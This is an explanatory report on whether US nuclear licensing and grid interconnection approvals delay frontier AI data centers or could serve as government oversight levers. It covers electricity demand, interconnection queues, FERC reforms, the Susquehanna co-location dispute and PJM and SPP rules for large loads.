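# Nuclear Licensing and Grid Interconnection as Chokepoints on Frontier AI

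## How AI data centers get power, and what would make an approval a chokepoint

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized computers companies use to train and run AI models. The largest now use about as much electricity as a mid-sized city. In the United States, a developer who wants that much power needs the agreement of a local government, a utility, the engineers who plan the grid, and usually several state agencies. A new nuclear reactor also requires a federal license.

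People debating AI and energy make two claims about these approvals. The first is that the approvals slow frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. The second is that governments could use the approvals to oversee that work, because companies need electricity and must deal with whoever approves their supply. The two claims need different evidence, and either could be true while the other is false.

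### Why AI takes so much electricity

Developers train a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers after each pass. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at about 100 septillion (10^26) calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, the run would take around 400 million years. Companies finish in a reasonable time by running hundreds of thousands of chips at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). At the three developers for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), the final training run took less than a quarter of spending on research computing. Most of the rest went to experiments and abandoned models.

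Running a finished model, called inference, uses little energy per question. A short message to a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. But ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users by June 2026, and newer uses such as video generation, long reasoning and agents that complete tasks on their own can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

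Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat in a small space. An ordinary data center uses about 10 kilowatts per cabinet of servers, while the processors in one current AI cabinet use more than 100, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the physical inputs to AI. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates fixed to the chips, and the cooling itself uses power. Epoch AI calculates that at peak operation, a server uses 1.53 watts for every watt its GPUs use. Networking and other computing equipment raise that by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and electrical losses raise it by a further factor of 1.4. The site therefore takes in 2.44 watts for every watt the GPUs use, so GPUs account for only about 40% of its power.

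A site's published size can therefore refer to either IT power, which covers the computing equipment, or facility power, which also includes cooling and losses. One large reactor produces about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A campus that takes that much from the grid has roughly 700 MW of IT power at these ratios, and about 400 MW of that reaches the GPUs.

### How much power AI uses now

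The largest known site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and has 1,246 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's latest data. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW, and the Stargate site that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. The order of the top sites is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first in early November, and its estimates, which rest largely on satellite images and permit files, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. The largest site's capacity has grown by much more than that margin. It was 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, and Epoch AI finds that it has since doubled about every ten months.

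Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips major manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power, close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW. The total is higher now. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its *AI energy use* page reports that hardware does about 40% more work per unit of energy each year. A rough calculation, dividing 2.6 by 1.4, suggests that power capacity nearly doubles annually, which would put it somewhere above 50 GW by the end of 2026. Actual consumption is lower, typically 60–80% of capacity at the sites Epoch AI tracks.

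Most of this equipment is in the United States. The country accounts for 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and China for about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. That share of the 30 GW is a little over 20 GW of American capacity at the end of 2025. Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses only a few percent of US electricity, less than air conditioning or lighting. The growth in demand matters more to the grid than the current level. US electricity demand rose 2% in 2025, and data centers of all kinds contributed about half of the increase, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

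These totals overstate what frontier AI needs. Epoch AI concludes, from estimates of how much computing each leading developer has, that most AI computing probably goes to other uses. A single campus also often serves several customers. An approval that slows data centers in general may therefore delay a recommendation engine or a bank's chatbot as easily as the next frontier model.

### One campus and its approvals

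A hypothetical developer wants to build a 1 GW campus on farmland in a state where a private company supplies the electricity. The developer has an option on the land and wants to switch on the first machines in two years.

A developer first needs approval from the county, whose board decides whether the land may be used for a data center and sets terms for noise, water, traffic and building height. The vote can be routine or can end the project, and some places have stopped accepting applications. SpaceX is awaiting such a decision in Cochise County, Arizona, where it has proposed a campus of up to 6 GW. The state's attorney general asked the county to postpone a vote due on December 9, 2026, and in late November the county was drafting its reply, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

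Meanwhile, the developer applies for power from the local utility, which in most states has a monopoly over its territory. The utility decides when it can supply the campus and under what contract, including the deposit and minimum monthly payment that protect it if the customer never takes the power.

The utility cannot promise a date without a grid study. Its planners decide what new lines, substations and transformers the grid needs to carry the load safely. They often work with the regional grid operator, such as PJM or MISO, which runs the region's transmission grid and power market. The planners add the campus to a computer model of the grid at the hour of highest demand, remove a major line or power plant from the model, and look for equipment that would overload. The study may take months, and any construction needed may take years. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades for the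 Arizona campus.

The state utility commission decides what a private utility may charge the campus and, in many states, whether the utility may build the lines and power plants the campus needs. Its main concern is to keep other customers from paying for that construction. City-owned utilities and rural cooperatives mostly answer to their own boards, so a developer in their territory may never deal with the commission.

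A state or local air agency issues a permit that sets how much pollution the site's generators may emit and what equipment must control it. Even a campus that takes all its power from the grid needs this permit, because it keeps diesel generators for emergencies. Plans for one of the data centers Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. Title V of the federal Clean Air Act puts heavy permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generation could reach that threshold within hours, which effectively confines diesel to backup.

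If the developer plans to use a new reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides whether the design and the site are safe enough. On the traditional route it does so twice, first for a construction permit and then for an operating license. For 1 GW the developer would need one large reactor or at least four small modular reactors, which are factory-made and produce up to about 300 MW each. The NRC has no authority over the campus that buys the electricity.

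The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) influences several of these steps but does not approve the campus itself. It regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power, so it decides which rules the regional grid operators follow. It has very limited authority over most of the Texas grid, and Texas has more of the large AI sites in Epoch AI's data than any other state.

### Connecting a plant and connecting a customer

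"Interconnection" covers two procedures. When a developer applies to connect a power plant to the grid, planners check whether the lines can carry its output to customers. The project waits in an interconnection queue, generally under procedures that FERC has approved. When a developer applies to connect a data center, planners check whether enough electricity can reach it in the worst hour of the year. Utilities and states have traditionally handled these applications. A figure for the gigawatts waiting in a queue may therefore count either future supply or future demand.

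A campus that relies on a new reactor some distance away needs both procedures to succeed, on top of the NRC license. Buying the reactor's output does not improve the campus's physical connection. Microsoft, for example, plans a 250 MW solar project as part of its Mount Pleasant development in Wisconsin, but the site gets its electricity mainly from natural gas, and the solar power will match that electricity only on paper. Developers can narrow the gap between buying power and receiving it through co-location, which means building beside a plant and drawing from it directly, though this raises its own regulatory questions.

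### Four tests for a chokepoint

An approval can be tiresome and expensive without being a chokepoint. The word is useful only for a step that meets all four of these conditions:

1. The project needs the step in order to operate.
2. The step is slow, or the thing it grants is scarce, compared with what developers plan.
3. Few gatekeepers control it.
4. Developers have no quick substitute.

Need is the condition that nuclear licensing has the most trouble meeting, because an AI data center can run on gas or on whatever mix the grid supplies. Only one federal agency can license a civilian power reactor, but that makes licensing a chokepoint for AI only if developers come to depend on new reactors.

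Whether a permit or transmission line takes too long depends on the developer's schedule. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. A one-year permit process fits within that period if it starts on the first day, but a five-year transmission project does not, even if five years is normal for transmission lines.

A county board can block a developer who has already bought land there, but its approval is a weak chokepoint on frontier AI as a whole because the project can move to one of thousands of other counties. There are far fewer regional grid operators and large utilities, so the grid connection is a stronger candidate for a chokepoint.

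The evidence on substitutes is the hardest to interpret. xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days with gas turbines, and Ostrovsky infers that companies able to pay for chips will probably be able to pay for power. The IEA does not think on-site gas is clearly faster at scale. It calculates that a data center running reliably on its own gas plants needs 30–70% more generating capacity than its demand, so the hypothetical 1 GW campus would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines at a time when manufacturers cannot keep up with orders. The xAI site was also only about a seventh of that size, and Epoch AI notes that the company may have installed turbines before it had permits for them. If so, part of its speed came from not waiting for an approval, and its timeline is a poor guide to how fast a developer can build while following the rules.

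### Delay and control

A timeline constraint is a step that unavoidably delays AI development, whether or not anyone intends it to. A slow approval may not qualify, because approvals run in parallel. Suppose county approval for the imaginary campus takes six months, the air permit one year, construction two years and the new transmission line four years, and all of them start at the same time. The campus would get power after four years, even if the county approved it in a week.

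A chip shortage can also hide a power delay. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that chip production has become a binding limit on the buildout in 2026. If a campus gets its electricity a year before its chips, the wait for power has not delayed it. When power does arrive last, the delay is expensive. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a 1 GW campus would lose over $5 billion, which explains why developers will pay a great deal to avoid the wait.

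An oversight lever is a step at which an authority can lawfully impose conditions on how AI is developed or used, whether or not that step causes delay. The authority also needs enough information to know when a condition applies and whether the company is complying with it.

The grid study for the imaginary campus could be a constraint without being a lever. It may lead to a four-year wait, but the planners' job is to keep the grid reliable. They learn how many megawatts the campus will take and how quickly its demand can swing, but not whether it will train a frontier model, and they have no authority to refuse a connection on that basis. Suppose instead that a state barred utilities from switching on any site above 100 MW until the owner had filed a safety plan for any frontier model it meant to train there, and that a state office checked each plan within a week. The requirement would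 delay almost nobody, but it would be a lever because the site could not get power without the plan.

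## Grid interconnection: why a connection can take years

The calculations for a grid connection take months. When the wait is longer, most of it comes from other projects in line, repeating the calculations when one of them drops out, and building the equipment that planners find the grid needs. The procedure for power plants follows federal rules in most of the country, and there are two decades of data on it. The procedure for large customers varies by utility.

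### A power plant's request

A developer that wants to connect a 500 MW gas plant applies to the transmission provider, either the regional grid operator or the local utility, and names the point on the grid where the plant would connect. The study deposit for a plant that size is $250,000, according to *FERC Makes Meaningful Revisions to Interconnection Process with Order No. 2023*, a summary of the current rules by the law firm Pierce Atwood. According to FERC's guide, the developer must also show that it controls 90% of the site, for example through ownership or a lease, and post a further deposit as evidence that it intends to build.

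Planners then add the plant to a computer model of the grid and run three kinds of calculation. In a power-flow study, they work out how much current each line would carry. Electricity spreads over every available path between a plant and its customers, so a new plant can overload a line several counties away. As with a data center, they repeat the study with lines and plants out of service, because the grid has to keep working if any one of them fails.

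A short-circuit study checks whether circuit breakers can handle a fault, such as a tree falling on a line. Current surges from nearby generators toward the damaged spot, and the breakers have to cut it off within a fraction of a second. Each new plant adds to the surge. If a substation's breakers can interrupt 40,000 amperes and the plant would raise the fault current to 42,000, the utility has to replace the breakers. In a stability study, planners simulate the seconds after a fault to check that generators stay synchronized and that the voltage recovers. Wind, solar and battery plants need extra attention in this study because they connect through electronics, which their owners must program to stay online through a disturbance.

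The planners end up with a list of equipment and prices. The developer pays for the plant's own connection and, in most regions, for a share of the "network upgrades", the changes to the wider grid that new plants require. Many developers withdraw when they see the bill. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this stage, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). For those who continue, engineers prepare a detailed design and a firmer price in a second study, called the facilities study.

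The developer and the transmission provider then sign an interconnection agreement, which sets who pays for what and how the plant may operate. The utility builds the upgrades, and engineers test the protective equipment before they energize the connection (bring it up to its working voltage). Even a signed agreement is weak evidence that the plant will be built. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink et al., 2025), an annual survey from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), found that by the end of 2024, developers had withdrawn from 36% of the agreements signed between 2000 and 2021.

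### A data center's request

The developer of a 500 MW data center usually applies to the local utility for a connection. The application gives the site, the maximum demand and a schedule, such as 100 MW in the first year and 200 MW more in each of the next two. The utility charges for a study and may ask for a much larger deposit to reserve the capacity.

Engineers use the same kind of model, but here they check whether the lines can bring enough electricity to the site and whether the voltage sags in the surrounding area. Breaker ratings seldom decide the outcome, because a data center adds little current to a short circuit. Stability sometimes does, because servers switch to their own batteries when the voltage dips. If 500 MW of demand disappears at once, the grid has too much generation.

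Even with a strong line to the site, the utility needs enough power plants in the region to meet demand on a hot afternoon, and any new plant has to go through its own interconnection queue. New Project Media's *MISO developing expedited queue process for large loads* reports that MISO, whose grid runs from Minnesota to Louisiana, counts a proposed plant in its studies of new customers only after the plant has a signed interconnection agreement. A data center and the plant that is supposed to supply it therefore go through separate studies, and the plant's usually takes much longer. In October 2026, MISO proposed a joint study that would take 120 days. Howland's *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (2026) reports that the study would be open to customers above 200 MW and new generation in the same zone, which generally means the same state. FERC's 2025 and 2026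 orders on large loads may push other regions in the same direction.

Costs are also divided differently. A large customer generally pays for the line and substation that serve it alone, but depending on the state, other customers may share the cost of strengthening the wider grid. Once the customer has signed a service contract, the utility may supply power in stages as it finishes each piece of construction. According to Works in Progress, xAI's first data center in Memphis could draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024.

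A data center has one large advantage over a power plant, which is that the utility can connect it without major construction if the developer picks a site where the lines and substation have spare capacity. A utility also normally has a duty to serve customers in its territory, so it seldom refuses a data center outright. It is more likely to offer a connection date that the developer cannot accept.

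### Why the queues grew

Transmission providers used to study power plants one at a time, in the order they applied. That worked when a few large plants applied each year. By the end of 2022, FERC counted more than 10,000 active requests, and transmission providers had finished 68% of that year's studies late.

Many of those plants were never likely to be built. Developers often had to apply to find out what a connection would cost at a particular site. When applying was cheap, it made sense to apply at several sites, wait for the prices and keep the best one. K&L Gates' *Order No. 2023 Interconnection Reform is Finally Here* (2023) recounts transmission providers' complaints that developers were "squatting" on multiple requests when only one would go ahead. Each extra request took up planners' time, and the resulting delays gave other developers a reason to apply before they had customers.

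The spare requests caused the most harm when developers withdrew them, because each project's share of upgrade costs depends on which other projects are connecting. Suppose planners study together three plants that would all use the same line, which has room for another 100 MW. Gas plant A would add 150 MW, solar plant B 90 MW and wind plant C 60 MW. The total is 300 MW, so the line would need a $300 million rebuild. Current federal rules divide such costs in proportion to each plant's contribution to the overload, so A would owe $150 million, B $90 million and C $60 million.

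Then A's investors pull out. B and C would still put 150 MW on a line with room for 100 MW, so the planners run the study again. If no cheaper fix is enough, B now owes $180 million and C owes $120 million. Both bills have doubled, although neither project has changed. If B cannot afford $180 million and also quits, the planners run a third study and find that C's 60 MW fits on the existing line. C's bill has gone from $60 million to $120 million to nothing, and its owner could hardly have arranged a loan at any point.

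Planners cannot skip these restudies, because the earlier results are wrong once A leaves. Works in Progress describes an extreme case in which a 242 MW wind farm was already running when a restudy nearly tripled its upgrade bill, from $33.5 million to $99 million. Late withdrawals cause the most trouble because other developers have had longer to plan around the project. Among the 2024 withdrawals whose stage Rand and colleagues could identify, more than a third came during or after the facilities study.

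Waiting for equipment can also delay a connection, and faster studies would not shorten that wait. A new connection may need large transformers, which change the voltage, and high-voltage circuit breakers. A limited number of manufacturers build both, largely to order, and data centers compete for them with power plants and with utilities replacing old equipment. Since the early 2020s, buyers have commonly waited two years or more for a large transformer. About 59 GW of clean energy projects were running an average of 19 months late in early 2026, according to a trade group study covered in Bloomberg Law's *Nearly 60 Gigawatts of US Clean Power Stalled, Trade Group Finds* (2026). That average combines delays from several causes, including supply constraints, interconnection and regulatory barriers.

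New transmission lines can take even longer, because a long line needs a route, permits along that route, and the consent or compensation of landowners. Works in Progress cites a survey in which power developers named transmission construction the top cause of delay.

Connection times in Texas suggest how much delay the upgrades cause. The state's main grid operator, ERCOT, lets a plant connect before anyone has strengthened the wider grid, and orders it to cut its output when the lines are full. Rand and colleagues found that ERCOT plants took an average of about 23 months to get from application to agreement. Plants elsewhere can ask for a similar "energy-only" service, with no guarantee that the grid can carry their output at busy times, but those that did took an average of 35 months, compared with 36 months for plants that wanted the guarantee. Offering energy-only service evidently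 saves little time if the rest of the procedure stays the same. ERCOT's plants do, however, run a greater risk of having to switch off when the lines are crowded.

### How long the wait is

The most commonly quoted figure is the median time from a plant's application to its first commercial operation. It was under 20 months for plants that opened in 2005, according to Works in Progress, and 55 months for plants that opened in 2024, according to Rand and colleagues.

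Newer figures are higher. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the 2025 median at 60 months (5 years). *Queues Are Healing* (2026), from the data company behind Interconnection.fyi, puts it at 5.5 years and reports a fall to 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026. The two 2025 figures probably differ because they cover different sets of plants.

| When the plants opened | Median wait from application to operation | Source |
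|---|---|---|
| 2005 | under 20 months | Works in Progress |
| 2008 | 22 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2015 | 36 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2024 | 55 months | Rand and colleagues |
| 2025 | 60 or 66 months | Advanced Energy United; Interconnection.fyi |
| First half of 2026 | about 58 months | Interconnection.fyi |

Much of this wait comes after the studies end. For plants that opened in 2024, the median time from signed agreement to operation was 35 months, up from 11 months in 2007, though Rand and colleagues had those dates for only about a quarter of completed plants. Solar plants in California have typically needed more than four years after signing, which Rand and colleagues attribute mainly to causes outside the interconnection process, such as finding a buyer for the power, getting permits and waiting for transmission lines.

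The national median also depends heavily on which regions report their dates. Texas, where connections are relatively quick, supplied 55% of the plants used to calculate the 55-month median, while MISO and New England supplied none, so the typical wait outside Texas in 2024 may well have been longer.

More importantly, the median covers only plants that opened. Suppose ten plants apply in the same year. Three open after three, four and five years, five give up, and two are still waiting after eight years. The median wait for the plants that opened is four years, but each developer had only a 30% chance of opening within five years.

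Completion rates are lower when measured by capacity. LBNL's July 2026 edition, as summarized by the American Public Power Association, found that only 13% of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was operating by the end of 2025. Developers had withdrawn 75%. Gas and nuclear plants have done better than average. In the previous edition, 17% of the gas capacity and 21% of the nuclear capacity requested between 2000 and 2019 had reached operation. Many of the other projects lacked a customer or financing from the start, so a low completion rate does not show that the queue stopped them.

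A median over completed plants also lags current conditions. A plant that opened in 2024 after a 55-month wait applied around the start of 2020, under rules no longer in force. PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and did not resume until 2026. Plants delayed by that pause will enter the median only when they open, so it could rise again even if current applications are moving faster.

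None of these numbers measures how long a data center waits. The 55-month figure describes power plants, although Works in Progress uses it in an article about why data centers cannot connect. It matters for a data center when the region has too little spare electricity and the utility needs new plants before it can serve the site.

### What Order 2023 and the regional reforms changed

FERC issued Order 2023 in July 2023 to clear the backlog. Transmission providers must now study plants in groups, called clusters, and finish each cluster study within 150 days. When a plant withdraws, the results usually change less in a large cluster than in a queue of individual studies, where every later plant may depend on an earlier plant's upgrades. The plants in a cluster also share the cost of the upgrades they need, so a single developer is less likely to pay for all of a major transmission line.

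The rest of the order is mostly meant to remove weak projects early. Developers must secure land before they apply and post larger deposits as the studies advance, and they may owe a penalty if their withdrawal harms the remaining projects. Transmission providers must publish maps of spare capacity, which should reduce the need to apply just to learn the price of connecting. They also face penalties for late studies, whereas before they only had to make "reasonable efforts" to finish on time.

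Some regions had started similar changes earlier. MISO distributes the money from withdrawal penalties among the projects that stay in the cluster, in proportion to their size, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Approves MISO Interconnection Queue Reforms, Rejects Overall Queue Cap*. In the three-plant example, if B is 300 MW and C is 200 MW, a $20 million penalty on A could reduce B's costs by $12 million and C's by $8 million, though both would still pay far more than before A left.

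The capacity waiting in the national queue fell from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023 to 2,061 GW at the end of 2025, according to LBNL's July 2026 figures. California's queue halved from 363 GW in 2023 to 182 GW in 2026, as S&P Global (2026) reports, although the Texas queue grew. Gas capacity in the national queue rose 86% in 2025, while solar, storage and wind all declined.

The reforms explain only part of this shrinkage. Federal tax changes probably drove some of the withdrawals in late 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026). Some of the shrinkage is also bookkeeping. PJM told developers with old requests to reapply under its new system by April 27, 2026, and removed 353 projects, totaling 43 GW, whose developers did not.

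Developers are quitting sooner, which is a better sign. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, compared with 40 months in 2024, according to Interconnection.fyi. PJM's first group under its new procedure shrank between rounds of study, as intended, from 306 projects at the start to 216 in the second round and 130 in the third. The three rounds took an average of 120, 183 and 152 days, according to PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026), for a total of about 15 months before any construction.

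It is less clear whether the reforms have made successful projects faster. Advanced Energy United had found no evidence by June 2026 that operators were processing requests more quickly (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform*). The drop in the median to 4.8 years is newer and more encouraging, but it covers only six months and could reflect a change in which plants happened to open. Signed agreements are a more useful early indicator. California, Texas, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool, which covers much of the central United States, each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity in 2025.

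MISO shows how an old backlog can delay a reformed system. Its rules allow about a year for a study cycle, but cycles were taking three to four years in October 2025, according to Westphal's *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*. Developers were still dropping out of the 2019 to 2021 cycles, which forced restudies and kept MISO from processing later cycles. Automation has not yet ended the delays, and RTO Insider's *MISO's 2022 and 2023 Queue Study Cycles Delayed Again* describes both cycles running late while MISO worked to produce their results with a new automated process.

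On November 20, 2026, FERC approved a plan to speed up MISO's legacy cycles, which contain about 125 GW of generation and storage. MISO had warned that those cycles would face further delay without the changes (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*). State regulators in the region supported the plan and expected it to "materially accelerate" the work (Howland, 2026, *States, renewable developers back MISO's accelerated interconnection queue plan*). The plan is too recent to have affected waiting times.

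Some operators have also introduced fast-track reviews. For two years, PJM will accept up to ten requests a year from plants of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). This could help a large gas plant that is ready to build. The effect on other projects depends on whether PJM has enough engineers to handle fast-track and regular requests at the same time.

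### How much of the data center queue is real

The queues for large customers also contain speculative requests, and there is a shorter record for estimating how many. In October 2025, data centers seeking connections in ERCOT had a combined demand of 143.5 GW, according to Works in Progress, while the highest demand the whole ERCOT grid had ever served was 85.9 GW.

Duplicate requests account for some of the excess. A company that wants one 1 GW campus may apply to four utilities in different states and build wherever it can get power first. Each utility receives a plausible request for 1 GW, so their forecasts together count 4 GW. Other applicants are land developers who have no tenant yet and hope that a place in the queue will attract one. Serious applicants also tend to ask for the most they might need, because asking for more later could mean another study.

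Planners discount these requests according to how committed each customer is. Suppose a utility has 10 GW of requests: 2 GW with signed contracts and deposits, 3 GW under study and 5 GW of early inquiries. If planners expect 90% of the first group to materialize, 40% of the second and 5% of the third, they forecast 3.25 GW. They may then reduce this forecast because data centers rarely draw all the power they have reserved. If they assume data centers draw 70% of it, which is in the middle of the range Epoch AI observes at large AI sites, the forecast falls to about 2.3 GW.

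The percentages are the weak point because LBNL's completion rates describe power plants, and utilities have little experience with gigawatt-scale data centers from which to estimate an equivalent rate. A utility that discounts too little may build lines and plants that other customers end up paying for, while discounting too much will leave it without equipment on order when the real campuses arrive. Transformers take years to obtain, so it cannot correct that mistake quickly.

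## US rules for connecting large loads and for building beside a power plant

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission and over wholesale sales, in which a generator sells to a utility or another reseller. States regulate retail sales to final customers, local distribution lines and the siting of power plants. Wilson and Li (2026) point out in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* that this division of authority was based on the assumptions that demand would grow predictably and that large customers would rarely deal directly with generators. Neither assumption holds for data centers.

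### One customer, two regulators

When a utility in PJM's territory agrees to supply a 500 MW data center, the sale is retail, so the state commission oversees the price and the contract. To deliver the power, the utility needs more transmission service from PJM, and FERC regulates the terms of that service. The data center rarely applies to PJM directly, although some states and utilities let large customers buy transmission separately from their electricity.

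Who pays for new lines also depends on both levels. According to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), PJM divides half the cost of a major regional line among its utility zones in proportion to their peak demand. It charges the other half to the zones that use the line, based on a calculation of power flows. If the data center requires a $400 million line, a zone in another state with 10% of the region's peak demand owes $20 million of the first half, even if its customers hardly use the line. The commission in that state then decides how much of the $20 million households pay, and the data center's own state has no control over that decision or PJM's allocation.

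### Susquehanna: who pays when a data center bypasses the grid

A developer may avoid many of these charges through co-location, which means building beside a power plant and taking electricity before it reaches the grid. Amazon and the power company Talen tried this at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, whose two reactors produce about 2.5 GW. Talen sold Amazon the neighboring data center campus in March 2024 for $650 million. The plant's interconnection agreement already allowed 300 MW of demand on the campus, and PJM asked FERC to approve an amendment raising the limit to 480 MW.

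Two large utilities, Exelon and American Electric Power, objected. PJM would not have counted the campus as a grid customer, so it would have paid no transmission charges. The utilities estimated that this could shift up to $140 million a year in charges to other customers. Talen replied that the campus would not use the grid, because protective equipment would disconnect it before it could draw any grid power. The utilities answered that it would still depend on the grid, because the reactors run in step with every other generator on the system, which keeps the frequency steady for anything attached to them.

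They also argued about supply. If the campus took 480 MW from an existing plant, PJM's other customers would have 480 MW less to call on during a heat wave, and nobody would have built a replacement. But the shortage would be just as large if the data center connected through the grid, because it would add 480 MW to the region's demand, which weakens the argument against co-location. How the campus connects does affect whether PJM includes it when planning how much generation the region needs, and whether the campus helps pay for that generation.

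FERC rejected the amendment on November 1, 2024, by two votes to one. It ruled only that PJM had not met the "high burden" of showing that the changes to its standard interconnection agreement were necessary, according to the Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's blog. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented, arguing that the decision was bad for reliability and national security. FERC upheld the decision in April 2025 but clarified that others could still file nonstandard agreements for co-located data centers.

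The refusal therefore left the general question open. In February 2025, FERC began a case on whether PJM's rules for co-location were clear enough. The same day, it rejected a proposal from Exelon's utilities to require any co-located customer synchronized with the grid to take one of the existing transmission services.

Talen and Amazon did not wait for one. In June 2025, they announced a new contract for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, four times the amount FERC had refused to allow on the campus. The contract did not require a new power plant. Talen would sell the electricity to Amazon as a retail supplier, and the local utility would deliver it over the grid. They planned to move the existing campus to this arrangement in spring 2026, after changes to the transmission equipment. Amazon gave up the savings on transmission charges but got a much larger supply that it could also use at other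 sites in Pennsylvania.

### The Energy Secretary's directive of October 2025

On October 23, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW to the transmission grid. He acted under a rarely used provision of the law that created the Energy Department. The provision lets the secretary propose a rule but leaves the decision to FERC. Wright asked for final action by April 30, 2026, according to a docket tracker from ACEG, a coalition that promotes transmission construction.

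Wright wanted planners to study data centers together with the plants that would serve them. A plant next to its customer sends less power across the wider grid, so the pair may need fewer new lines than either would need alone. He also made a broad legal argument that FERC should control how large customers connect to the grid, because it already controls how power plants connect and large customers affect the grid and wholesale prices in similar ways. States would keep their authority over retail sales and siting.

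PJM (2025) warned that a uniform national process would bring its own costs and delays, as the process for power plants had, and that these could undermine the directive's goal of speed. It also wanted local utilities to stay involved in the studies because they own the equipment and know it best. The directive itself changed nothing for developers. FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments and, in mid-April, postponed its decision until June.

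### PJM's new services for co-located data centers

FERC moved faster on co-location. On December 18, 2025, it found PJM's tariff, which sets the prices and terms of its services, unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear rules for co-located customers. Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* describes three new services that PJM must offer as alternatives to its ordinary service, which keeps enough grid capacity available to meet a customer's full demand.

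| New service | What PJM has to deliver | What the developer gains or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim non-firm | Power when the grid can spare it, until the utility finishes the upgrades for full service | Can start sooner, but may face cuts in the meantime |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount that the customer reserves | Pays for less grid capacity, but must stay within the limit |
| Non-firm contract demand | Power when the grid has room and there is no emergency | Pays no charge for generation capacity, but has no guarantee of grid power |

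For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 500 MW gas plant could reserve 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan to supply only that much. If the gas plant broke down, the data center would have to limit its grid use to 100 MW and cover the rest with its own backup generators or stop some of its work. Its basic transmission charge would be about a fifth of the charge for 500 MW, because FERC told the utilities to base the firm rate on the ordinary one. It would still pay on its full 500 MW for regulation, which balances supply and demand from moment to moment, and for black start, which restarts the grid after a blackout.

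These terms give each side at Susquehanna part of what it wanted. A co-located customer can avoid paying for grid capacity it does not reserve, as Talen wanted, but it cannot claim to be independent of the grid while its generator is connected to it. Some parties also sought an extra charge for customers that reserve no power but depend on the grid to keep their generators synchronized, but FERC found too little evidence to justify one.

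FERC filled in many of the details on June 18, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). Non-firm service should generally cost less than firm service, and a customer on firm contract demand cannot switch to non-firm service for five years. PJM will cut power to non-firm customers before firm ones. Non-firm customers need equipment that physically limits what they draw, since FERC doubted that fines alone would stop a data center from taking power in an emergency. A customer that disobeys a second instruction to cut its use will lose access to the new services, though it can still apply for ordinary service.

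After an existing plant and a neighboring data center sign a contract, PJM still has to study the change and amend the plant's interconnection agreement before the plant can start supplying the data center. The plant's owner pays for any upgrades. PJM proposed to start the three new services on June 1, 2029, nearly three and a half years after the original order, because it needs to change its software and its market for generation capacity. FERC urged it to consider an earlier date, but a developer that wants to open in 2028 cannot count on any of these services.

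### SPP's 90-day track for nearby power plants

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP) wrote its own rules without waiting for an order, and FERC accepted them on January 14, 2026. They cover new customers of at least 50 MW on high-voltage lines and at least 10 MW on lines of 69 kilovolts or less. According to Climate Solutions Law, a legal blog, these customers undergo a more rigorous study than others and must accept more control over their operations. They must send SPP hourly demand forecasts, let the grid operator disconnect them remotely, and change their demand by no more than 20 MW per minute. At that rate, a 500 MW data center would take at least 25 minutes to go from zero to full power.

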